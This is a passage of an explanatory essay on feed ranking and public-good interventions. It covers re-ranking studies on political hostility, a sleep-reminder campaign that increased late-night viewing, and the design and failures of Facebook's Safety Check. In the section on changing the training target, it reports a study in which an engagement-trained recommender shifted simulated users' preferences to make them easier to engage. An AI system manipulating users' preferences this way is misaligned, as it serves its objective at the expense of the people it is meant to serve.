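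Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms' rankings do not always maximize use, so some platforms could increase their social value without losing money. This may be true of X, but the extension changed all three platforms at once, so some people may have moved from a duller Facebook to a more pleasant X. Among participants who had not used X before their feeds changed, time on Facebook barely fell, which fits this explanation, though these people may differ in other ways. If so, X might not gain anything if it were the only platform to change its ranking.

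Piccardi's experiment also leaves open whether re-ranking reduces engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version Science published in November 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Overall, the loss of engagement seems small enough that a platform could choose to accept it, but not reliably zero.

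### Ten days on X and three months on Facebook

Piccardi's team studied 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. After three days of ordinary use, some spent a week with hostile posts ranked lower in their feeds, and others spent a week with extra hostile posts added. Each treatment had its own control group.

People with less hostility in their feeds felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on the 100-degree scale, and those with more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The first group also reported less anger and sadness when asked within the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

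The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This common comparison makes a modest change sound dramatic. The warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees, so it might be close to zero. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%. It is a little surprising that such different changes in exposure had similar effects, though the inserted posts were among the most hostile available.

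Experiments with Meta found no detectable change in polarization after three months of a chronological feed or a feed without untrustworthy sources. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, sees the research on X as a direct challenge to the chronological-feed result. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argues in the same article that the results are compatible, because changing people's exposure to political viewpoints often has little effect, whereas changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable one.

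Quattrociocchi's explanation seems better, partly because the treatments differed so much in size. Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 11% of them hostile, and the re-ranking removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day. Removing untrustworthy sources from Facebook took away about three posts out of 250, and many of those may have been polite. A chronological feed changes far more posts, but it changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources, and these effects could offset each other.

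Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X between the For You and chronological feeds, and Stray and colleagues note that this did not change affective polarization either. So X being angrier than Facebook doesn't fully explain the difference.

Timing and statistical power probably matter too. Piccardi's team measured attitudes the day after the treatment ended, during a heated campaign, among people who saw a lot of politics. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually have small effects on such outcomes, and small effects are easy to miss. If the true effect of Stray's methods is 0.027 standard deviations, an experiment as precise as theirs would detect it only about 60% of the time, so finding no detectable change often can't rule out an effect that small.

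### Outside the browser

Browser extensions can't alter the feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray's team recruited people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so many could still get the usual ranking on their phones most of the time. This probably makes the measured effects too small. But people who use X on a laptop and let researchers re-rank their feeds may also respond differently from other users.

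An experiment on a few thousand people also gives creators no reason to change what they write. Stray and colleagues expect that platform-wide use would encourage journalists and politicians to be more constructive, and that less polarized users would in turn share less polarizing posts. That may happen, but creators could also learn to write whatever the classifier scores highly. The team dropped one of Perspective's measures, "nuance", because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had ranked by it, people would soon have learned to pad their posts. A campaign could similarly raise the scores of its attacks by opening them with a touching personal story.

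Competition could also weaken the effect. Stray's participants had the same ranking method on all three sites, but a real company would probably act alone. People who enjoy political fights could move to a rival, and the most combative creators could follow. The platform's average post would then become more civil without anyone's attitudes improving. No extension study has tested this, and doing so would be difficult without several companies' cooperation.

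The platform's own model also keeps learning from how people use the altered feed and may adapt in ways the researchers can't see.

These limits are frustrating because the alternatives are not obviously better. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access, that mock platforms lack the variety of real content, and that survey experiments may not reflect real use. It proposes using language-model agents, which would cost much less than recruiting 9,386 Americans. But an agent's report that it feels warmer toward Republicans is weak evidence about how a Democrat would feel.

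### Whose values?

Someone has to choose the items in the rubric. "Support for partisan violence" is easy to defend, but "opposition to bipartisan cooperation" describes many ordinary politicians. Piccardi's classifier counted 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. This may reflect a real difference in what people saw, or the classifier may detect one side's insults more readily. Either way, a platform that used the rubric would demote more of what Republicans see and face the same accusations that Facebook feared over its scores for news publishers.

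Re-ranking also depends on the company that makes the classifier. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. The closure affects two of Stray's five methods, including one of the two that significantly reduced polarization. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for the research fields that used the service as a measuring instrument. A platform that relied on another company's service to define civility would also need a replacement if that service closed.

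General-purpose language models are easier to replace and take instructions in plain English, but those instructions don't fully explain the resulting ranking. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) gave three models the same prompt with a social objective and found the same pattern in all of them. Its artificial test cases showed whether a model followed a post's topic or its partisan leaning when the two conflicted, but not why.

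Letting users choose their own values could avoid the argument over which ones a feed should promote. Piccardi's team has published its code for others to build on, and the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) suggests that such tools may eventually give people control over their feeds.

In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets Bluesky users describe the feed they want, such as thoughtful posts by climate experts and no shouting. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules, which the user can edit. The system collects posts, scores them against the rules and orders them by the user's preferred mix of relevance, recency and popularity. In a trial over several weeks, 15 people found new material and filtered out toxic posts, but making a feed took more effort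 than they were used to, and some found it tiring.

Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension, requires less effort from users. It writes a rubric for each stated preference and refines it through quick questions during viewing. It also inserts and removes videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own recommender learns the preference. This is a clever use of an engagement-trained system, because the software supplies the engagement that users wish they had shown. Participants who got its prompts spent 59% of their watch time on videos they wanted to see, compared with 21% for those who did not. This trial was also small, with only 15 people, so Barua and colleagues can show that the idea is workable but not how the public would use it.

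User control addresses the objection that a company or a professor is imposing values on everyone, but it is less effective at producing public benefits. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility fell overall, but mainly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Someone can want a feed full of insults about the other party, and a system that follows their preferences will provide it. People are also unlikely to write a rule about evacuation orders before there is a fire. User-directed feeds would still need some common rules for content that matters to other people.

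Cost has been another obstacle. El Malki and colleagues list it, along with delay and safety, among the reasons few large platforms use language models to rank their main feeds. Models have become much cheaper since Piccardi's team used GPT-3.5, and a shared rubric lowers the cost further because the platform scores each post only once. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 100 million people each see 100 posts a day, that each post has 1,000 viewers, and that scoring a post costs a hundredth of a cent. A shared rubric would cost $1,000 a day. If everyone wrote their own rules, the platform would have to score each post separately for each viewer, which would cost $1 million a day. A platform that wants one definition of hostility for everybody can probably afford it already, so falling prices matter most for feeds that users direct themselves.

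## How a learning recommender can turn a public-good campaign into engagement

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that a platform ran inside its own ranking, whereas the re-ranking experiments relied on browser extensions. One of China's largest short-video apps promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Targeted users spent more time on the app late at night, and still did so eight weeks after the campaign ended.

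### The sleep-reminder experiment

The app has more than 400 million daily users and shows a typical user about 400 videos a day in an engagement-ranked feed. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded friendly messages, mostly under 30 seconds long, saying it was late and time for bed.

From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform added a constant to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign added at most one video to the roughly 3,200 a typical user would see over the eight days.

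The researchers sampled 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. The two groups had used the app about equally in the week before. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still get one through the normal ranking.

Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the four-fifths of the group who never received a reminder. If the campaign affected only people who received one, it increased their late-night use by 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, which is a good reason to want a replication.

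A separate weekly analysis shows how long the difference lasted.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 weeks after | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 weeks after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% | No significant difference |

The late-night effect is statistically strong in every week. The later effects on total use are less certain, and half of those in the first six weeks after the campaign are significant only at the 10% level. The daily analysis behind the 14.75% figure seems to treat each person's eight days as independent, which makes its margins of error too narrow. The weekly analysis doesn't have this problem and gives a similar result.

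Two checks support the result. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no effect, as expected. The campaign also didn't change how long people watched live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control.

The one hint that the reminders worked comes from people with no late-night use in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this result is only marginally significant.

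### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign accidentally taught the recommender what people would watch. Their explanation has five steps.

1. The system underestimates how much someone would watch celebrity videos, so it shows few of them.
2. It therefore gets little evidence that its estimate is wrong. Changing the ranking has a cost, so weak evidence leaves the ranking as it is. The researchers call this range of evidence the "inaction zone".
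3. The boost puts a celebrity video in the feed anyway. This is forced exploration, because the system has to try something that its own estimate would have ruled out.
4. The person watches, and the system retrains on the response.
5. The boost ends, but the new ranking remains.

The paper's appendix turns this into a model. Let θ be the share of celebrity videos that would get someone to watch the most, and m the system's estimate of θ. Normally the system sets the celebrity share of the feed, s, equal to m. In the simplest version, the amount of viewing is

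G = 1 − (θ − s)²

so viewing is highest when s = θ. After new data arrive, the system forms a new estimate:

m_new = (1 − ω)m + ωθ

Here ω is the weight on the new data, and it is larger when the data are more informative. The system changes the feed only if the expected gain, (m_new − m)², exceeds K, the cost of updating.

The appendix includes an example with θ = 0.9 and m = 0.5. The table adds invented values for the boost, the weights and the cost (0.04).

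| | No campaign | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity share during the campaign week | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Viewing during the campaign week | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Weight on the new data, ω | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| New estimate | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Expected gain from updating | 0.0064 | 0.1225 |
| Does the gain exceed 0.04? | No | Yes |
| Celebrity share afterward | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Viewing afterward | 0.84 | 0.9975 |

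Without the campaign, the system has some evidence that its estimate is too low but does not act on it. With the campaign, it raises the celebrity share to 0.85 and keeps it there after the boost ends. Viewing of everything else falls from 0.42 to 0.15 because celebrity videos take up most of the feed.

The actual changes were far smaller because celebrity videos made up only about 2% of recommendations. During the campaign, games' share of the feed rose by 3.9% in relative terms, while current affairs' share fell by 1.8% and books' share by 2.4%. People still played slightly more civic news videos in total because they used the app more.

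The model has two important limitations. Its gain in viewing is permanent, whereas the real late-night effect halved within a week of the campaign's end. It also equates more viewing with a better match between the feed and the person, even though the person might rather be asleep.

### Was it really the algorithm?

The experiment randomized the boost but not the retraining, so the evidence that the campaign backfired is stronger than the evidence for why it did. Novelty is a poor explanation, as is the idea that the reminder simply drew attention to late-night viewing, because either effect should fade quickly, especially after a single video.

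A stronger alternative explanation is that the celebrities advertised celebrity content. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring what the system recommended separately from how often people played the recommended videos. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign had larger gains in recommendations (p < 0.001), but not significantly larger gains in the rate at which people played recommended videos (p = 0.23). Advertising should have made people especially keen on those categories, so this is decent evidence that the system changed its recommendations.

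But play rates rose in almost every category. The researchers suggest the system got better at picking videos within each category. Tired people may also be more likely to let a video run.

Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by 1.5% during the campaign and was only 0.6% higher over the next eight weeks, while the share of games stayed up by 3.9%. If the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most. The app may tend to show more games at three in the morning, since its ranking takes account of the time of day. In that case, the extra late-night use could have caused the change in the feed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help to settle this.

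Habit is another possibility, because someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing it. The researchers object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not change the mix of content. This objection is weaker if the mix depends on the time of day.

Their theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are largest for that group, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The experiment didn't include reminders from unknown people, so it can't show whether a duller campaign would have backfired.

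Evidence from other studies on retraining is mixed. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers trained one model on data from a system that deliberately showed videos whose appeal was uncertain, and another on data from the ordinary system. They then used both models in the ordinary system. The first model satisfied users more, and its advantage grew over three months. So data from an altered feed can improve recommendations in the ordinary one.

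However, Su and colleagues also say that exploration on 1% to 5% of traffic is often too small to change a model trained on everyone's data. The sleep campaign was much smaller than that, so it would have had to work mainly through each person's own profile, which depends mostly on that person's viewing history. Retraining is still the best single explanation for the whole pattern, but it's hard to be confident that one reminder changed a profile for two months.

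### A boost doesn't change the objective

Even if retraining explains only part of this result, the campaign had a basic weakness because a boost changes what the feed shows while the training objective still rewards engagement. Someone who sees the reminder and closes the app gives the system one short session, which looks like a failure under that objective, while someone who watches 40 more videos gives it 40 new examples of what keeps people watching. Compass trains a recommender this way on purpose, but the sleep campaign may have accidentally trained its recommender to keep people watching.

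A recommender that learns from a boost can also end up showing the promoted content less. In *Guiding the Recommender*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 2,560 posts that creators had paid to promote on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, with 2,560 unpromoted posts. They grouped the posts by click rate before the promotion and followed them for up to two weeks afterward. Promoted posts that started with low click rates got more than 200% more engagement than similar unpromoted posts, while those that started with high click rates got about 25% fewer views and clicks.

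The researchers think paid promotion showed the better posts to people who weren't interested, and the system treated their lack of clicks as a sign of poor quality. Creators chose which posts to promote, so other differences may explain some of the gap. But the mechanism would be a serious problem for the evacuation notice. If a platform boosted it across a county and few people clicked, the system might show the fire service's next notice to fewer people.

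### Keeping the campaign out of training

One remedy is to exclude the campaign's data from training. Some field evidence suggests that boosts spread through shared data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a global recommender that boosted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content was higher where viewing overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the system applied what it learned from one group to another.

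Deciding what to exclude is difficult. Dropping only people's responses to the reminders would lose almost no data, but the videos they watched afterward would still affect training. Dropping every late-night session in the treatment group would be safer but would lose much more data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that separating the data makes learning less efficient, particularly when one group is small.

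Weighting the training data is a possible compromise. In Si (2023), *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, a model estimates how likely each observation is to have come from the treatment or the control group, and training gives less weight to data that doesn't fit the group in question. This worked well in simulations, though Brennan and colleagues think these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

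These methods are meant to make experiments more accurate, and none of the studies tested them on a public-good campaign. A platform could test them with three groups: one without the campaign, one with it, and one with the campaign but with its data excluded from training. If late-night use rose in the second group but not the third, the likely cause would be retraining on the campaign's data, and the platform could prevent the rise by excluding that data.

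A platform may not want the remedy, because exploration is valuable. When Su and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, about 50% more videos reached high levels of positive interaction over three months. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use campaigns to discover users' hidden preferences, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with using campaigns to improve well-being.

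### Holdouts and longer tests

A holdout group, which doesn't get the campaign, is useful whatever the cause. Without one, the platform could have judged the campaign a success just by counting views of the sleep reminders. But the campaign may also affect a holdout group that shares a model with everyone else. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make their estimates too low, because the control group would move in the same direction as the treatment group. They also expect little spillover, since only 10% of users were in the treatment group. This is reasonable, but they did not measure the spillover directly.

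The problem would be worse for a campaign aimed at almost everyone, because the holdout's recommendations would come from a model trained mostly on campaign data. Brennan and colleagues simulated three alternatives: assigning whole clusters of similar users to one group, separating the training data, and separating both the users and the content. All three reduced the bias, but assigning clusters made the results less precise, and separation left each model with less training data. For a national health campaign, leaving a few regions out of the campaign might be the most practical choice.

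Measuring late-night use could have shown the campaign backfiring in its first week, so choosing the right outcome mattered more here than running a longer test. Longer tests would show how long an effect lasts, and they matter more when learning is slow. According to Su and colleagues, ordinary tests often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it, because the benefits take time to appear. A sleep campaign could similarly reduce use at first and increase it later.

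### Changing the training target

Training the system toward something other than engagement raises the question of whether the campaign revealed an existing preference or created a new one. Luo and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the system discovers them. But *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to know whether a retrained system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. These can also happen together, as they might during a week of late nights.

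In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, if they developed certain preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed them toward those preferences. The researchers then changed its target to give equal weight to engagement under the users' current preferences, the items' fit with their original preferences, and the items' fit with the preferences that random recommendations would have produced.

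| | Engagement only | Changed target |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Fit with original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit with preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Changing the target greatly reduced the shift in preferences, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but no platform would. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. The new target also wouldn't necessarily help anyone sleep, since a person may have preferred to watch videos until 3 a.m. from the start.

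*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. These limits might catch a sudden rise in late-night viewing. But a successful sleep or vaccination campaign also changes what people want, so the platform would need exemptions, and someone would have to decide which campaigns deserved them.

A well-being feature can have engagement as its explicit target. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) designed an algorithm that learns when to suggest a break. In their model, constant use exhausts a person's interest and a break restores it, so the algorithm schedules breaks to maximize long-term engagement. It outperformed short-sighted methods in tests with partly simulated data. These breaks might well prevent burnout, but the target doesn't reward breaks that would lead someone to use the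 app less in the long run.

Turning personalization off had more encouraging results on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In a field experiment reported in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), people paid to switch it off for four weeks used Douyin less afterward than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. People paid to stop using Douyin showed no significant change in later use, and their mental health got worse. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a trial of whether telling users about the benefits persuades them to switch personalization off.

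A platform could also put the reminder outside the ranked feed. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues designed a week-long field study of this approach on four short-video platforms. The reminder was either a pop-up or interference, visual or vibrating, that gradually increased as people scrolled. But if someone dismisses a pop-up and keeps scrolling, the recommender still learns from whatever they watch next.

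## Alerts attached to a feed: Facebook's Safety Check, Local Alerts and missing-child notices

Since 2014, Facebook has also launched three alert modules, so that urgent messages don't have to compete with other posts in the ranking.

| Tool | Who decides to send it | Who gets it | How it reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Check | Facebook staff, and later software | People in a disaster area, then their friends | A notification and a prompt in the feed |
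| Local Alerts | A local government, health agency or emergency service | Local followers of its page, and people who signed up for local updates | A notification and a label on the post |
| Missing-child alerts | Police and a child-protection organization | People in the search area | A fixed slot in the feed |

Safety Check asks people near a disaster whether they are safe and passes their answers to friends. It doesn't tell them which road to take, but people asked whether they are safe after an explosion have good reason to think one has occurred. Brookings' *Are you safe?*, a commentary on the tool, argues that check-ins also serve as a warning to people nearby to stay away.

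### Finding everyone in the area

Safety Check grew out of a message board that Facebook engineers in Japan built after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami (Gleit, Zeng and Cottle, *Introducing Safety Check*). Until it launched in October 2014, people in a disaster had to write an ordinary post and hope the feed showed it to their friends. Peter Cottle, the tool's lead engineer, said in a talk covered by The Daily Texan (2016) that only 4% of people who opened Facebook in a disaster area posted anything. Safety Check let people tap an "I'm Safe" button instead, and Facebook would notify their friends.

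Most Facebook features run when someone opens the app, but Safety Check has to find and contact everyone in the affected area. In an engineering article from around mid-2016, Facebook explained why this was difficult. A constantly updated index of everyone's location would have taken a lot of storage and computing power for a rarely used tool. Checking every profile after a disaster in a small city would have been wasteful, since almost everyone checked would live elsewhere. The engineers instead searched outward from the disaster through people's friendships.

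1. When Facebook activates a crisis, it switches on a small piece of code, called a hook, that runs each time anyone in the world loads their News Feed.
2. If the person is outside the affected area, nothing happens. If they are inside it, they get a prompt in the feed and a notification.
3. A separate pool of machines then goes through that person's friends and sends a notification to each one in the area.
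4. The machines repeat the search with the friends of each person they find, until they run out of new people in the area.

Suppose an earthquake hits a town where 60 of Ana's 300 friends live. When Ana opens her feed, the software invites her to mark herself safe and then checks whether each of her friends is in town. It notifies the 60 who are, including Ben, who isn't using his phone, and queues a search of their friends. It doesn't search the friends of the other 240. It also keeps a record of whom it has invited, so it skips Ana when she appears on Ben's list of friends.

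The search doesn't use the ranking score, but it benefits from the habits an engagement-ranked feed encourages. It starts quickly because people check their feeds often. Cottle acknowledged that it favours active, well-connected users, so it could easily miss someone who rarely opens the app and has few local friends on Facebook.

A search of about 100,000 people takes minutes, and one covering several million takes 10 to 15 minutes. After the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, Facebook invited 3 million people in just under five minutes, according to High Scalability's *How Facebook Tells Your Friends You're Safe in a Disaster*, a summary of talks by the engineers. The Daily Texan's report of a later talk by Cottle puts the time at ten minutes. Sending the invitations took about a billion checks, more than 300 for each one.

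If everyone has 500 friends, three rounds of the search could create 125 million jobs (500 × 500 × 500), which Facebook's monitoring would flag as a runaway program. The engineers therefore set a maximum request rate, above which the system rejects some requests at random. For roughly the first five seconds of a launch, the system counts requests without starting any jobs, because the data centres need that time to arrive at a shared total.

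Delays between data centres also meant that two of them sometimes invited the same person at once. The engineers had not expected this to matter much, but people who got two notifications thought they must be in real danger. A shared lock now prevents the second notification.

A tool that runs only in emergencies might have a fault that nobody notices until it fails in one. Facebook therefore ran practice launches every 12 hours for a range of places, devices and network conditions. These used the real search but wrote the results to a database instead of notifying anyone, and staff got a warning if the number of people found was outside the usual range. This was a sensible test of whether the software found people, but it didn't test whether the event was serious, whether the message made sense or whether the linked articles were true. Those untested parts later caused most of the trouble.

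### What counts as a disaster

All of these times start when someone activates the tool. In Altadena, the first evacuation order for the worst-hit area came more than nine hours after the fire started, and a ten-minute search does little to shorten a delay like that. At first, a Facebook engineer had to enter the details of each crisis by hand, and the few employees who could do it all worked in one time zone. Facebook solved that problem with a tool that trained teams around the world could use, but someone still had to choose which crises to activate it for.

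In its first year, Facebook activated Safety Check for eight events, all natural disasters. In November 2015, it activated Safety Check for the terrorist attacks in Paris, but it had not done so for bombings that killed 43 people in Beirut the day before. Many people took this as evidence that the company cared more about Western lives.

Alex Schultz, Facebook's vice president of growth, replied that the company chose Paris because it "observed a lot of activity on Facebook", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics say Facebook's Safety Check reveals a double standard*. That may well be true, but activity depends on how many people in a city use Facebook and how much attention they get from the rest of the world, so a company that chooses cities by activity will tend to repeat the bias its critics complained about.

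Schultz made a better argument in the same public post, quoted by Fortune (2015), that the tool is less suited to some kinds of crisis. Wars and epidemics have no clear beginning or end, he wrote, and it is "impossible to know when someone is truly 'safe.'" The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a wildfire. Someone who marks themselves safe at six may be in danger by eight if the wind changes, and by then their friends may have stopped worrying.

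The decision to include attacks also led people to expect Facebook to activate Safety Check for other events. Cottle said that the top comments on Facebook's announcements were always from people asking why it hadn't activated the tool somewhere else, and that Safety Check had become a "barometer" of how much an event mattered. On June 2, 2016, the company began testing a way for users to activate it, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is learning when to use Safety Check for disasters*. User activation became the standard method in November.

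### A report and fifty posts

The new trigger has two parts (Gleit, 2016, *Facebook's Social Good Forum*). First, an outside company reports an incident, and Facebook's software takes the alert's title from that report. Then, if a lot of people in the area are talking about it, the software prompts them to mark themselves safe, and they can invite others.

Real Life's *Safety in Numbers* identifies the outside companies as iJET and NC4, which track crises around the world. A Facebook employee told the magazine that their criteria for a crisis were proprietary. The software searches posts by keyword and location to find people discussing the incident. The Intercept's *Who Decides When a Protest Becomes a Facebook "Disaster"?* puts the threshold at 50 users.

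Reports from monitoring companies and discussion online each make up for a weakness in the other. The companies report plenty of incidents that nobody nearby has noticed, and people online sometimes panic about nothing. But even together, the two show only that something has happened and that people are discussing it, not that anyone is in danger.

Automation can still leave bias in Safety Check, although The Daily Texan's report suggests that it eliminates "any possible bias". Fifty people are one in 100,000 users in a metropolitan area with five million, but one in 100 in a town with 5,000. If the threshold is the same everywhere, a burst pipe in a big city might pass it more easily than a landslide in a village. Schultz had cited activity on Facebook as a reason for choosing Paris, and the new trigger made activity a formal requirement. Safety Check bypasses the ranking, but it still depends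 on people posting, which is one of the things an engagement-ranked feed rewards.

The method can be very fast. Ten days into the test, a gunman attacked a nightclub in Orlando around 2 a.m. Facebook's software activated Safety Check 11 minutes before the police announced the attack, according to Quartz. It was the tool's first use in the United States, and CityLab's *Amid Orlando Attack, Facebook Turns On 'Safety Check' for the First Time* (2016) found that people were grateful for it and disheartened that they needed it.

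Those 11 minutes would have helped families more than people in the nightclub, who already knew. Still, this is probably the best evidence that posts can reveal a real emergency before an official statement does. A sensitive trigger will also activate for many events that turn out to be minor, so one early success doesn't show that its sensitivity was set correctly.

Three months later, the software activated Safety Check in Charlotte, North Carolina, during protests over the police killing of Keith Scott. The Intercept objected that the feature, hosted at facebook.com/disaster, was treating a protest like an earthquake. The article reproduced a map that shaded the whole city and quoted a user who said the only people they had seen marking themselves safe were white and far from the protests.

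This evidence is anecdotal, as The Intercept admits, and the danger was real. Someone had shot a protester, who later died, and the city was under a curfew, so families had good reason to ask whether people downtown were all right. The objection is stronger on the size of the area, because when people miles from a protest say they are safe, their friends may reasonably conclude that the whole city is dangerous.

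### Counting the activations

Automation greatly increased how often Facebook used the tool.

| Period | How the activations started | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to December 2015 | Staff | 11 |
| January to May 2016 | Staff | 17 |
| June to early September 2016 | Software | 232 |
| Total by June 2017 | Both | More than 600 |
| Total by March 2018 | Both | More than 1,000 |

The first two figures are from Facebook's engineering article, and they add up to the "about 28" that Cottle gave for staff launches. The third figure is also from Cottle. The 2017 total is from *Announcing Updates to Safety Check* (Gleit, 2017), and the 2018 total is from Fortune (2018). Activations rose from 28 in a year and a half to more than two a day.

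Other counts are harder to reconcile. Real Life reports 39 activations by staff over two years, which is possible if staff launched another 11 between June and November 2016, when both methods were in use. Argentum IT's blog post *For Emergency Purposes Only* places all 39 between December 2014 and December 2015. Facebook's figure for that period is 11, so the post is almost certainly wrong.

The activations also differed in size. When staff launched Safety Check, Facebook notified everyone it could find in the area, while a community launch began with the people who were posting and spread through their invitations. The 232 launches therefore shouldn't be read as citywide alarms. Fortune's figure of more than 3 billion notifications includes messages telling people elsewhere that a friend was safe, so it is a poor measure of how many people in danger received a warning.

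### Where the alerts went wrong

Safety Check has failed at least once at each of its four tasks: judging an incident, describing it, finding the right people and giving them somewhere to learn more.

In January 2017, a commuter train derailed at Atlantic Terminal in Brooklyn. Nobody died and the injuries were minor, but Facebook asked users to mark themselves safe. The trigger worked as designed, since the report was true and people were talking about it, but the design included no reliable measure of severity.

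An alert's title can also be too vague to help. In July 2016, after a shooting in one Chicago neighbourhood, users saw an alert called "The Violent Crime in Chicago, Illinois", which identified neither the neighbourhood nor the shooting. Residents said publicly, and may have told Brookings' commentators, that they were confused.

Safety Check has mistakenly alerted people far from the danger. On March 27, 2016, a suicide bomber killed at least 65 people in a park in Lahore, Pakistan. Facebook staff activated Safety Check, and people in Los Angeles, London and Johannesburg got notifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook mistakenly asks people worldwide if they're OK after deadly Pakistan bombing* (2016). Some were text messages asking, "Are you affected by the explosion?" DW's *Facebook 'sorry' over safety check glitch* (2016) notes that these messages didn't give the explosion's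 location.

Many of those people were terrified that a bomb had gone off nearby. If the message had named Lahore, someone in London would have seen at once that it was a mistake. Facebook apologized but didn't disclose the cause or how many people it had wrongly notified, according to The Week's *Facebook's 'safety check' feature malfunctioned on Sunday, and some users were terrified*. The practice launches should catch an error this large, since they compare the number of people found with the number expected. Facebook described these launches only after the Lahore error, so they may have been a response to it.

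Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale. When a second major earthquake struck Nepal in May 2015, people in Britain could mark themselves safe. Real Life recounts that news outlets and angry friends blamed those who did for disrespecting the victims, although an apparent fault in Facebook's software had given them the option.

Some location errors are unavoidable. Safety Check originally estimated people's location from the city in their profile, the city where they were using the internet and, if they had turned it on, the Nearby Friends feature. A profile can be years out of date. Facebook included a button for people to say they were outside the affected area, which is a good way to correct a mistake but doesn't prevent the initial fright.

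### Bangkok

On December 27, 2016, several of these steps failed together. A man threw small explosives into the grounds of Government House in Bangkok from a nearby rooftop. At about 11 a.m., Facebook began showing people in the city an alert called "The Explosion in Bangkok, Thailand". It cited "Media Sources" as confirmation.

People who clicked for more information found articles about a different explosion, the deadly bombing of the Erawan Shrine in August 2015. Quartz traced one article to a website called Bangkok Informer, and DW's *Facebook creates bogus bomb scare in Bangkok* (2016) mentions a BBC article. Facebook didn't take the alert down until about 10 p.m. By then, many people had marked themselves safe, which would have sent the news on to their friends.

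Local media had confirmed an explosion in Bangkok, so American technology blogs weren't quite right when they reported that fake news had fooled Facebook again. But the alert was wrong about nearly everything else a reader needed to know. Its title didn't indicate that the explosives were small, its area was the entire city, and its links led to coverage of a much worse event that also matched the words "explosion" and "Bangkok".

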